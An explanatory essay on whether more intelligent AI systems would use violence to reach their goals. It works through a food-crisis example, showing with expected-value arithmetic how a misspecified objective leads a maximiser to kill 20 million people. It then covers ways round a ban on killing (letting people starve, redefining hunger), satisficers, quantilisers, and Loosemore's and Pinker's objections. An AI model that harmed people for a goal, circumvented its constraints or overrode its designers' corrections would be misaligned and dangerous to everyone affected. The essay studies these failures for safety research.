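# Does greater intelligence make an AI choose any means, including violence?

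## What the question asks and what intelligence means in it

In AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, intelligence usually means the ability to achieve goals. Researchers disagree about whether this ability makes an AI willing to use any means that work, including violence. Some argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would kill people if that best served its goal. Others expect that a machine able to reason abstractly and plan far ahead would recognise the drawbacks of violence and find a better way to reach its goal.

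Suppose a government asks an AI system to solve a food shortage. The system could increase the supply through better seed, less waste or imported grain. It could also kill people or drive them out until there is enough food for those who remain. Would a more intelligent system be more or less likely to choose the second approach?

Neither answer requires the AI to be hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains dangerous behaviour as a result of optimisation. A system selects the actions that improve its chances of completing a task, and some of those actions may hurt people. According to the paper, this does not mean that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

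Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, discuss a case similar to the food crisis, in which a very powerful machine has the final goal of minimising human suffering. It seemed to them that the machine would find a way to kill everyone painlessly, since without humans there is no human suffering. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, gives much the same example, but its discussion of misaligned systems also traces unintended harm to a lack of proper understanding of context. A machine that misunderstands its context is, in a way, not intelligent enough, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm's machine is extremely intelligent and has a bad goal. We need to clarify what "intelligence" means before we can say which description fits the food crisis.

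### Three senses of intelligence

Psychologists measure intelligence with tests. Alfred Binet built the first modern one in 1905 from 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and children's results predicted how well they did at school. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman named this general factor g. A modern IQ score places a person on a bell curve with a mean of 100, so it always compares that person with others. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argue that such a scale suits machines badly, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and every advance in technology would shift the curve.

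Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists and others, and based their own on what these share: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.

A system can do well on intelligence tests and still be unable to achieve its goals. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding asks what would happen if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster and power plants would deliver no more energy, because what people can do depends on their technology and culture as well as their brains. He criticizes writers on AI for shifting from "cognitive abilities" to "the ability to achieve goals in general" without noticing. In the food crisis, a system with superb test results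 might have no means of feeding or removing anyone.

In everyday speech, "intelligence" covers more than either of these. Muehlhauser and Helm cite research in which laypeople associate intelligence with being creative, socially competent, careful and correct, and dissociate it from dishonesty and unreliability. They suspect this is partly a halo effect, in which people feel warmly about intelligence and so expect other good traits to come with it. But the everyday sense has a respectable precedent in Binet, who took the fundamental faculty in intelligence to be judgement, "otherwise called good sense, practical sense".

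If intelligence includes good judgement, that definition nearly settles the food-crisis question. Someone who ends a famine by massacre has shown appalling judgement, so the massacre counts as evidence of low intelligence. But defining the word this way doesn't make anyone safer, because a machine could lack judgement and still be superb at reaching goals. We would still have to ask whether such machines also tend to have good judgement. For that reason, "intelligence" without a qualifier will mean the ability to achieve goals across many environments.

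### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into mathematics. They write the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. $\mu$ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.

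$\Upsilon$ is the sum of the agent's expected scores in every environment, with simple environments given more weight than complex ones. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 13-bit one for an eighth of that. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low total because it scores well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards gets a higher total. Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, since $K$ is not computable, and Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition, not a practical test.

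The weights are controversial because they rest on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects this use of the razor. Different weights would change the order of some agents, but the sum would still have no separate term for how an agent earned its reward, which is the feature that matters most for violence. In an environment that gives more reward as the number of hungry people falls, an agent that grows grain and an agent that kills the hungry could earn the same $V$, and therefore the same credit for intelligence. Only a change in what the environment rewards would give them different scores.

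### Optimisation power in bits

A second measure concerns results in a single situation. Optimisation power is how far a system can push the world towards outcomes that rank high by its own standard, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a way to quantify it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. List all possible outcomes and rank them by the system's preferences. Then count how many are at least as good as the one the system reached:

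$$\text{optimisation power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{all possible outcomes}}{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one reached}}$$

A system that reaches an outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. One in a million is about 20 bits, and one in a trillion about 40. Counting outcomes works only if they are all equally likely to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later comparison of several such measures, therefore assumes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action.

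Yudkowsky describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as a number of bits of optimization power in any one domain. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a village idiot who was told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account could suddenly steer the world more than Einstein could, without having become any cleverer.

Another reader described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. About half of all outcomes already satisfy the goal, so by this measure the AI can exert at most about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around a star to power a search for any sign that the coin survived. The reader meant this as an objection to the measure, but it also shows that the number of bits doesn't measure how drastic the means were.

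Yudkowsky notes in his own essay that, by the second law of thermodynamics, forcing a switch into the right position pushes disorder somewhere else, for instance by radiating a photon of waste heat. Nobody minds this side effect, because nobody cares about the photon. Optimisation in general puts order into the variables that the optimiser cares about and adds disorder to the rest. The worry about the food crisis is that people, or most of what they value, might be among the variables the optimiser doesn't care about.

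### Goals, objectives and constraints

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety, uses air travel as its example. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a special drive to buy tickets. Similarly, a system could set about removing people without any separate drive to do so. Agents with very different final goals may also share some instrumental ones, such as acquiring resources. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

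In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He sets aside richer notions of rationality that count some preferences as irrational. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis builds on this and holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

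An objective is the measure by which a system ranks outcomes and plans. Plans have uncertain results, so the relevant figure is usually the expected score: the average over possible results, each weighted by its probability. A maximiser picks the plan with the highest expected score. If $P$ is the set of available plans and $U$ the objective, it chooses

$$p^* = \underset{p \in P}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid p]$$

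A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score meets a set threshold, so it can stop searching once it finds one, even if better plans exist.

A constraint is a rule that excludes some plans however well they score on the objective. In the formula, a constraint against killing would remove every plan that involves killing from $P$ before the plans are compared. A penalty for killing inside $U$ is weaker, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. The exclusion can also be part of the goal itself. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips without using any superconductors. This agent won't use superconducting cables even if they are the best way to move energy. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) also allows for goals that rest on a deontological commitment, a duty that holds whatever the results.

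An objective is misspecified when it leaves out something its author cares about. For example, "minimise the number of hungry people" is misspecified because killing hungry people would reduce their number, and its author presumably wants them to live.

### Instrumental efficiency

Predictions about highly intelligent machines often lean on one further idea. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much expected utility as the best strategy the observer can think of. Utility here means the score under the agent's own preferences, and the comparison covers only options that the agent actually has. In symbols, with $U_A$ for the agent's preferences and $p_A$ for its plan,

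$$\mathbb{E}[U_A \mid p_A] \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}[U_A \mid p]$$

for every available plan $p$ in that domain that the observer can come up with.

Efficiency is relative, so an efficient agent need not be perfect. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, who will never find a better move by studying the board. Arbital does not call it efficient relative to all of humanity, since some of its odd moves may be real mistakes. Companies fall well short even of the chess program's standard, since outsiders often point out errors that a firm has been making for years, and they are often right. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes the ideal case as a machine that outputs whatever leads to the most of what the agent is after, with no habits or favourite moves of its own.

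The idea is useful in practice for ruling out bad predictions. If someone claims that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would do X, and a listener can see that Y would produce more paperclips, the listener should doubt the claim. One critic replies on the same page that few arguments about superintelligence need such a strong property, and that safety remains the same kind of problem once a machine becomes smarter than people in every way. A defender of the idea concedes there that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires.

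The definition does not determine which plans are permitted. A prohibition on killing can be built into the agent's preferences, so that plans involving killing score terribly, or into its options, so that those plans are unavailable. Suppose a system with such a prohibition finds the best non-violent answer to the food crisis. Even if killing a million people would have balanced the food supply sooner, the system would not be inefficient for not choosing that plan, because the plan either ranks low by the system's own standard or is not open to it. Efficiency is part of capability, which is what a system can do. Propensity, which is what it tends to choose, also depends on its objective and constraints.

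### The argument for violence

With these terms in place, the argument that an intelligent system would solve the food crisis by force has four premises.

1. The more intelligent a system is, the better it finds the best means to its objective.
2. The system ranks plans by one objective, such as a low number of hungry people, and carries out the plan that ranks highest.
3. A plan that removes people ranks higher than every plan that does not.
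4. Nothing else in the system, whether another goal or a constraint, counts against removing people.

Therefore a sufficiently intelligent system removes people. Greater intelligence makes this more likely, because a weaker system might not find the plan or a way to carry it out.

The premise about finding the best means is conceptual because it more or less follows from the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. If intelligence meant skill on tests, the premise would be an empirical claim about whether people who do well on tests are also good at getting what they want. Whether a system ranks plans by a single objective is an empirical question that depends on how its developers built and trained it.

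The claim that removal ranks highest is partly arithmetic and partly empirical. Under the objective "minimise the number of hungry people", a country with no people gets a perfect score. Whether an attempt to empty the country has the highest expected score depends on how likely the attempt is to fail, how people would respond, and what resources the alternatives would take. Removal could help and still be worse than an alternative. Arbital gives the example of paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco, which would get a traveller there but is a bad plan if somebody else sells the ticket for $400. Those who accept the claim usually have a general reason. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that healthy, free and flourishing people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so a machine would have to care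 about people to keep them alive and well.

The claim that nothing else counts against removal is again an empirical claim about a particular system. It also raises the conceptual question of whether enough intelligence would necessarily supply the missing concern for people. According to the orthogonality thesis, it would not necessarily do so. *Extinction Risks from AI* sets out a broader argument for the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, "pursued to the extreme", ends in human extinction. One step in the argument is that the real world offers ample ways around any restriction on an agent. If that step is correct, a system's constraints might fail to stop it. The paper does not try to settle whether the hypothesis is true.

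### The argument for peace

The counter-argument starts from the same idea of intelligence.

1. Intelligence includes abstract reasoning and long-range planning.
2. Abstract reasoning and long-range planning reveal the costs of violence and the better alternatives to it.
3. By the system's own objective, these costs and alternatives are large enough to put a peaceful plan on top.

Therefore a more intelligent system chooses peace.

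The conclusion does not follow without a premise about the system's own objective, which people who make this argument often leave out. A system could foresee every death in a war and give those deaths no weight.

The claim that intelligence includes abstraction and foresight is conceptual. Legg and Hutter quote a statement by 52 experts that lists planning and abstract thinking among the components of intelligence, and they count both among the capacities that make an agent good at reaching goals. They illustrate foresight with a playground slide. In each round, an agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a much larger one by sliding down. An agent that looks only one round ahead always rests, while one that looks two rounds ahead climbs and earns more than five times as much over the first two rounds. Other things equal, looking further ahead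 gives an agent a higher $\Upsilon$, their measure of intelligence.

What a system would foresee about the effects of violence is an empirical question. Violence may provoke resistance, destroy the labour and trust on which food production depends, and cost more than importing grain. In some circumstances it may do none of this. Whether these effects count against violence in the system's ranking depends partly on the facts and partly on the system's objective, and so on how people built it.

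Another argument for the peaceful conclusion is that smarter and wiser machines would be more moral. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) calls this conceivable but identifies three premises it requires, including that the true moral claims are good for humans when AIs apply them. The argument from foresight needs no such premise, so it would apply even to a system with no moral concern, provided that violence is a poor way to achieve the system's objective.

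The two arguments therefore conflict directly on one claim, that removing people ranks highest. If an observer can describe a peaceful plan with a higher expected score than removing people, under the system's own objective, that claim is false for any system that is efficient relative to the observer. This does not refute the other premises of the argument for violence. A system with nothing that counts against removing people will keep to the peaceful plan only while that plan scores better.

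## The food crisis worked through as a choice among plans

A small example shows when removing people ranks highest and when it does not. All its figures are made up.

A country has 100 million people but only 80 million rations, each enough to feed one person for a year. If nobody acts, 20 million people will go hungry. The government turns to an AI system, which finds two plans.

- **Imports:** The country buys grain abroad and redistributes what it already has. This is certain to work, but it leaves 3 million people hungry.
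- **Removal:** The system kills 20 million people, so that the 80 million rations are enough for the survivors. This works with probability 0.999. If the attempt fails, nobody dies and 20 million people go hungry.

Suppose the instruction was "minimise the number of hungry people". Imports leave 3 million people hungry. Removal leaves nobody hungry if it works and 20 million if it fails. The probability of failure is 0.001, so the expected number is 0.001 × 20 million, or 20,000. This is fewer than with imports, so a maximiser with this objective chooses removal.

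Now suppose the instruction was "maximise the number of people fed". Imports feed 97 million people, while removal feeds 80 million whether or not the attempt works, so the same maximiser now chooses imports.

The two instructions sound alike because they are equivalent when the population is fixed. One more person fed then means one fewer hungry. They differ only when a plan changes the size of the population, a possibility that whoever wrote the first instruction probably never considered.

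Maximising the number of people fed has faults of its own. Once imports feed 97 million people, killing the other 3 million would not change the score, so the system would have no reason to avoid it. A country with 150 million people fed and 50 million starving would also score higher than one with 100 million people and no hunger.

### Measures that improve when people die

Real poverty statistics have the same fault. *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2003) points out that the death of a poor person reduces poverty on every commonly used measure. The simplest measure is the head-count ratio, the share of the population that is poor. If 20 people in a village of 100 are poor, the ratio is 20%. If one of the 20 dies, 19 of the remaining 99 people are poor, and the ratio falls to about 19.2%.

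Hunger statistics work the same way, because both the number and the percentage of hungry people would fall if those people died. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates in *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) that 645 million people faced hunger in 2025. UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026) puts that at 7.8% of the world's population, down from 8.1% in 2024. The flaw does little harm while officials use the figures to track progress, because they would not mistake a massacre for success. It would matter a great deal if a powerful system's only objective were to lower one of these figures.

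Kanbur and Mukherjee's remedy is to keep counting people who died early. They choose a normal lifespan, such as 80 years, and include everyone who would be alive today if they had lived that long. They assign each dead person the income that person would probably have had. Imagine a society with one rich person, who lives for 80 years, and one poor person, who lives for 40 and is then replaced by another poor person. At any moment, half of the living are poor. The corrected measure also includes the poor person who died early, so two out of three are poor.

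In the food crisis, this correction would keep the 20 million victims on the list of hungry people, so removal would score 20 million, the same as doing nothing.

### How much a death has to count

Counting a dead person as one hungry person is only one possible choice. More generally, the objective could be to minimise

$$H + wD$$

where $H$ is the number of hungry people, $D$ is the number of people the system kills, and $w$ says how many hungry people one death counts for. In millions, imports score 3. Removal has an expected score of 0.02 for hunger, plus $w$ times 19.98 expected deaths. It wins only if

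$$0.02 + 19.98\,w < 3, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w < 0.149$$

So the system chooses removal over imports only if it gives a death less than about 0.15 times the weight of one person going hungry.

A more capable system might find a better peaceful plan. Suppose it designs a new way of farming that feeds everyone with probability 0.99 and otherwise leaves 20 million people hungry. The options now look like this, in millions of people:

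| Plan | Expected hungry | Expected fed | Expected killed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Imports | 3 | 97 | 0 |
| New farming | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0 |
| Removal | 0.02 | 80 | 19.98 |

Removal now wins only if $0.02 + 19.98\,w < 0.2$, so the threshold for $w$ falls to about 0.009. If $f$ is the probability that farming works and $r$ the probability that removal works, the general rule is that removal wins when

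$$w < 1 - \frac{f}{r}$$

The more reliable the farming plan is, the less weight the system has to give to life to choose it. If it gives life no weight, it still chooses removal, because removal leaves an expected 20,000 people hungry and farming leaves 200,000. It would then choose farming only if farming were more reliable than removal. Greater capability might make either plan more reliable, and knowing only that a system is more capable doesn't tell us which plan would improve faster.

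These thresholds also apply only if the system must choose a single plan. A capable planner could combine plans by importing grain and then trying to kill the 3 million people who are still hungry, again with a 0.999 chance of success. This scores better than imports alone whenever $w$ is below 1, because each death takes one hungry person off the count. The system could also try the new farming method first and kill 20 million people only if the harvest failed, which scores better than farming alone, again whenever $w$ is below 1. Starting with farming instead of imports reduces the expected number of deaths from about 3 million to about 200,000, but the weight on life needed to rule out killing altogether stays the same.

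Economists offer some guidance on the weight. *Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) combines poverty and early death in one index and argues that a year of life lost is at least as bad as a year in poverty. If a year of hunger is comparable to a year in poverty, the weight should be well above 1, since a person who is killed usually loses many years. For example, someone who dies at 30 loses 40 years if we count deaths before 70 as premature.

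Baland and colleagues also show that a simple average of a poverty rate and a death rate can improve when a poor person dies. In their example, two people are born each year and nobody lives for more than two years. At first, the two newborns are well off and the two one-year-olds are poor. Half the population is poor and nobody has died early, so the average is 0.25. If one poor child is dead instead, a third of the living are poor and a quarter of all those born in the last two years are dead, which raises the average to about 0.29. If both are dead, nobody living is poor and half of those born are dead, so the second death improves the average, returning it to 0.25.

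A maximiser could exploit this. If poverty had slightly more than half the weight, the society with two dead children would score best of the three. Baland and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing both the number of poor people and the number of premature deaths by the same total, which includes the dead.

### Why a weaker system can look peaceful

Suppose deaths have no weight and the system can choose only between imports and removal. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding at removal, that plan leaves an expected 10 million people hungry, so the system imports grain. If it improves enough that its chance of success passes 85%, the expected number falls below 3 million and it chooses removal instead.

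Someone who watched this system buy grain and harm nobody might conclude that its objective was safe. If an upgrade then raised its chance of success to 0.999, it would switch to removal without any change in the objective.

The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* describes this as a general problem with goals that seem safe in a weak AI. An ordinary spam filter can only sort messages, but a very powerful system with the goal of reducing spam could have all spammers killed, or decide that killing everyone was the only sure solution. The spam filter's good record would be little evidence of how it would use that power.

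### When the food supply depends on people

So far, the example has assumed that the country has 80 million rations however many people it has. But people grow, move and prepare food. Suppose instead that the food supply is proportional to the population, at 0.8 rations per person. If 20 million people die, the remaining 80 million have 64 million rations, and 16 million are still hungry. Imports leave only 3 million hungry, so importing food is the better plan even if deaths are given no weight.

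This helps only if the system cannot carry out a more extreme plan. With 0.8 rations per person, a fifth of the remaining population is always hungry, however many people the system removes. The number of hungry people reaches zero only when nobody is left, so removing everyone gets a perfect score. The system could also keep the harvest intact by picking victims who produce no food, such as infants and the very old. This reason for sparing people also weakens as farming depends less on human labour.

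### Hunger without a shortage

The example also assumes that people are hungry because there isn't enough food. The economist Amartya Sen challenged this explanation of famine. *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993) reviews his argument that a shortage did not cause the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. *Professor Sen's version*, a critic's summary of the case, reports that by Sen's figures, Bengal had more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. But in Sen's account, wartime inflation changed who could buy it. Some groups earned more and ate more, which left little for everyone else. Osmani notes that some critics dispute Sen's accounts of particular famines.

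Sen instead asks what food each person can legally obtain with what they own, including their labour, and with any state benefits they are entitled to. Osmani gives the example of a fisherman who sells fish to buy rice. He may starve if he loses his boat or his catch is poor. He may also starve if the price of fish falls sharply against the price of rice, even if there is as much rice as before. Sen accepts that shortages can cause famines, but he argues that looking at the total food supply misses other causes and doesn't explain why some groups starve while others eat well.

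This makes peaceful plans more promising than the first version of the example suggests. If the country has 100 million rations but 20 million people are too poor to buy them, cash payments or paid work could let everyone eat without imports. Killing 20 million people at random would leave most of the poor still unable to pay unless food became much cheaper. A system that understood the cause of the hunger would find the better plan more easily.

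Current hunger also has causes that a planner could address. According to UN News, the UN agencies behind the 2026 report warn that conflict in the Middle East, extreme weather and aid cuts threaten recent progress. Processing, logistics and wholesale account for 70 to 75% of what consumers pay for food. The FAO's chief economist expects 510 to 520 million people to still be hungry in 2030, depending on how long the crisis around the Strait of Hormuz raises energy and fertiliser prices. Better transport and cheaper fertiliser could therefore help without the need to invent a new crop.

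But even a perfect understanding of famine would not correct the objective. Killing the 20 million people who couldn't afford food would still reduce the number of hungry people to zero.

### Why optimisation pushes omitted variables to extremes

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) explains in general terms what goes wrong here. When a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but the objective depends on only $k$ of them, with $k$ smaller than $n$, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

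In the food crisis, the omitted variable is the number of deaths. The objective doesn't penalize killing a hungry person, so the system never does better by stopping while hungry people remain. Russell's claim is about what often happens, not what must happen. A system has no reason to change an omitted variable if doing so neither improves the score nor frees resources.

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes Russell as saying that the primary concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means how well the expected results score on the system's own objective. By that standard, removing hungry people is an excellent decision for a system that only minimises their number.

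Bostrom calls this kind of result perverse instantiation, meaning that the system meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation*, describes a narrower version, in which the best-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of what is possible. He discusses an early proposal to give AIs the goal of making people smile. An AI trained on pictures of smiles might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces, because the goal doesn't specify their size and making them smaller allows the AI to make more.

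Other examples come closer to the food crisis. The Conversation describes an AI that must increase happiness as measured by surveys. It could publicly execute anyone who reports being unhappy, which would remove low scores and discourage honest answers. Russell's point also applies when the objective sounds kind. Yudkowsky notes that maximising human safety would drive human freedom to zero.

Putting everything people care about into the objective is difficult because people leave so much unsaid. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Conn (2016) imagines a household robot that has to cook a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house. It cooks the cat because nobody told it that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. Conn also describes Russell's proposal for a robot that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns from their behaviour.

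### Banning killing

The simplest fix is a constraint against killing. It rules out removal, so the system chooses the new farming plan. This works in the example as stated.

A real system would have many more plans to choose from, and some would obey the ban but defeat its purpose. The system could delay food deliveries and let people starve, which would lower the number of hungry people without the system directly killing anyone. It could drive hungry people across the border. If it only minimized the number of hungry people, it could also prevent births, since a smaller population would eventually mean fewer hungry people. Africa's hunger rate fell from 20.3% in 2024 to 20.0% in 2025, according to UN News, but because of rapid population growth the continent now has 309 million hungry people, more than Asia.

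The system could instead change the definition of hunger. If 100 million people share 80 million rations equally, each gets 0.8 of a ration. Everyone is hungry by the original standard, but nobody is hungry if the system lowers the standard to 0.75 of a ration.

Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. His example is an AI that has to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it moves less than that to build other machines, which build more machines and flood the workplace again. The ban removed one extreme plan, but the best remaining plan was also extreme.

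A broader ban would start to exclude good plans. For example, a rule against any plan that might cause a death would rule out importing food, since ships and lorries have accidents. The rule needs to distinguish between killing people to reduce hunger and accepting a small risk of accidents while delivering food.

The philosopher Robert Nozick developed a principled version of such rules in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of their goals. An introduction to his work by Essential Scholars (2022) explains that these constraints rule out actions that are possible but wrong. The actions are wrong because each person has a separate life and, unlike a hammer, is not a tool for other people's ends. On this view, the system may not treat 20 million people as a means of feeding the other 80 million.

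A side constraint against killing is different from the goal of minimising killings. Suppose food riots will kill 50,000 people unless the system first kills 1,000 rioters. A system that minimises killings will kill the rioters, but one with a side constraint against killing will not.

A side constraint against killing also differs from a large weight on death, which a big enough gain can still outweigh. Suppose a merchant has locked away enough food for 5,000 people, and the only way to get it is to kill him. Even if $w$ is 1,000, the system will kill him. A side constraint would rule that out no matter how many people were hungry.

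This strictness is also the main objection to side constraints. If killing one person were the only way to save billions, many people would think it right, but an absolute prohibition would still forbid it. A practical reason to accept such a prohibition for an AI system, though, is that the system might wrongly conclude that killing was necessary, and a fixed rule would stop it from acting on the mistake.

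Side constraints do less to stop a system from letting people die. Nozick's constraints protect people from what others do to them, but they don't require anyone to feed the hungry. A system that obeyed them could still have the objective "minimise the number of hungry people" and reduce that number by letting people starve. It would also need an objective that gave it a reason to keep people alive.

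### Settling for a good enough plan

Another fix is to make the system less ambitious. A satisficer in the food crisis might accept any plan expected to leave 3 million or fewer people hungry. Imports, the new farming method and removal all qualify, so if the system finds removal first, it has no reason to reject it.

The system may not find plans in a random order. Yudkowsky points out that some part of it may still optimise something during the search. For example, the component that suggests plans might minimise disk space, and so favour drastic plans that are simple to describe. Building another AI that is a maximiser could also be a good enough way to reach the target.

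Some designs only look like satisficers. Suppose the system scores 1 if at most 3 million people are hungry and 0 otherwise. No outcome can score above 1, but the system still maximises its expected score. With the original figures, it chooses imports, which are certain to reach the target. No real import plan is certain, however. If imports had a 0.998 chance of reaching the target and removal had a 0.999 chance, the system would kill 20 million people to raise the chance of success by 0.001. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the cauldron. An AI that has already filled it might flood the room to raise the probability that it stays full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

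### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful way of limiting optimisation, which she called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of actions, $\gamma$, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent, favouring those that are more likely under $\gamma$.

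An action that people would almost never take therefore remains unlikely even if it has the highest score. A system that picks from the top 10% can make any action at most 10 times as likely as it was in $\gamma$. If it picks from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. More generally, if $q$ is the fraction from which it picks and $c$ is any cost that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

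Suppose officials in the food crisis would choose removal one time in a million. A maximiser with no concern for life would choose it every time. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% would choose it at most one time in 10,000. This limit holds even if the objective leaves out deaths, which is the main advantage over simple satisficing. Quantilisers may also avoid building a maximiser to act for them, provided that choice is rare under $\gamma$.

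The remaining risk could be serious. One chance in 10,000 of killing 20 million people means 2,000 expected deaths, compared with 20 if the system copied the officials. If the system made 1,000 separate decisions with the same risk, the chance of at least one massacre would be almost 10%. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ came from the decisions of brutal governments, removal might not be rare.

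A quantiliser is also less likely to choose good plans that are unusual. Few officials would have thought of the new farming method. If they would choose it one time in 10,000, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% would choose it at most one time in 100, even though the method would feed an expected 2.8 million more people than imports would.

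## Whether an intelligent system would take the instruction literally

Every fix so far assumes that the system would take "minimise the number of hungry people" literally. Many people find this the least believable part of the story, because a system clever enough to end a famine would surely know that the government wanted hungry people to be fed and did not mean for them to be killed.

### Loosemore's contradiction

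Loosemore develops this objection into a full argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to a scenario in which a machine that must maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In Muehlhauser's version, the machine rewires people to be happiest sitting in jars, because that is easier. Loosemore points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet Muehlhauser calls the machine superintelligent. Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's scenario of molecular smiley faces, in which an AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

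A defender could answer that machines may have strange goals. Loosemore therefore looks for a contradiction inside the machine that doesn't depend on human values. His argument would apply to the food crisis as follows.

1. A highly intelligent system knows that its own reasoning can go wrong. Some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. The officials tell it that the plan to kill people comes from a mistake in its design and goes against what they wanted.
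3. The system can carry on only if it treats its conclusion as beyond doubt. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
4. No coherent system could know that it is fallible and act as if it were infallible.

He adds that a system with this flaw would have ignored evidence of its own errors throughout its development, so it's hard to see how it became superintelligent. He expects such a system to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

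The argument works well against mistaken beliefs. If the system thought that killing 20 million people would leave the harvest unchanged, and agronomists showed that the harvest would halve, ignoring them would give it worse results by its own standard, so a more intelligent system would listen. But the officials' complaint doesn't identify a mistaken belief. The system correctly predicts that killing hungry people will lower the number of hungry people. It can also accept that the officials gave it the wrong objective, since that is consistent with both the prediction and the plan. Loosemore's conclusion depends on counting a conflict with the designers' intentions as a "perfect example" of a reasoning error.

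Loosemore also argues that designers could add "checking code" that compares the system's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky agrees that this is a good idea but warns that a system built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it would do so before checking whether they approved. In another version of the essay, he says that Yudkowsky's machine fails only because Yudkowsky ranked efficiency above everything else, and that a designer could easily rank it far lower. A reader of the essay replied that the scenarios are only examples from a much larger set of possible failures, which nobody could list in advance.

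Loosemore seems right that people could build a system that checks first. Its safety would then come from how they ranked its priorities. An equally intelligent system with a different ranking might not check.

### Pinker's engineers

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, accepts that a system designed only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, but says that this is why nobody would ever build one. He accuses Russell and others of imagining outlandish technologies without obvious safeguards and then pointing out that we need safeguards. In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a system that pursued one goal and ignored every other "artificially stupid".

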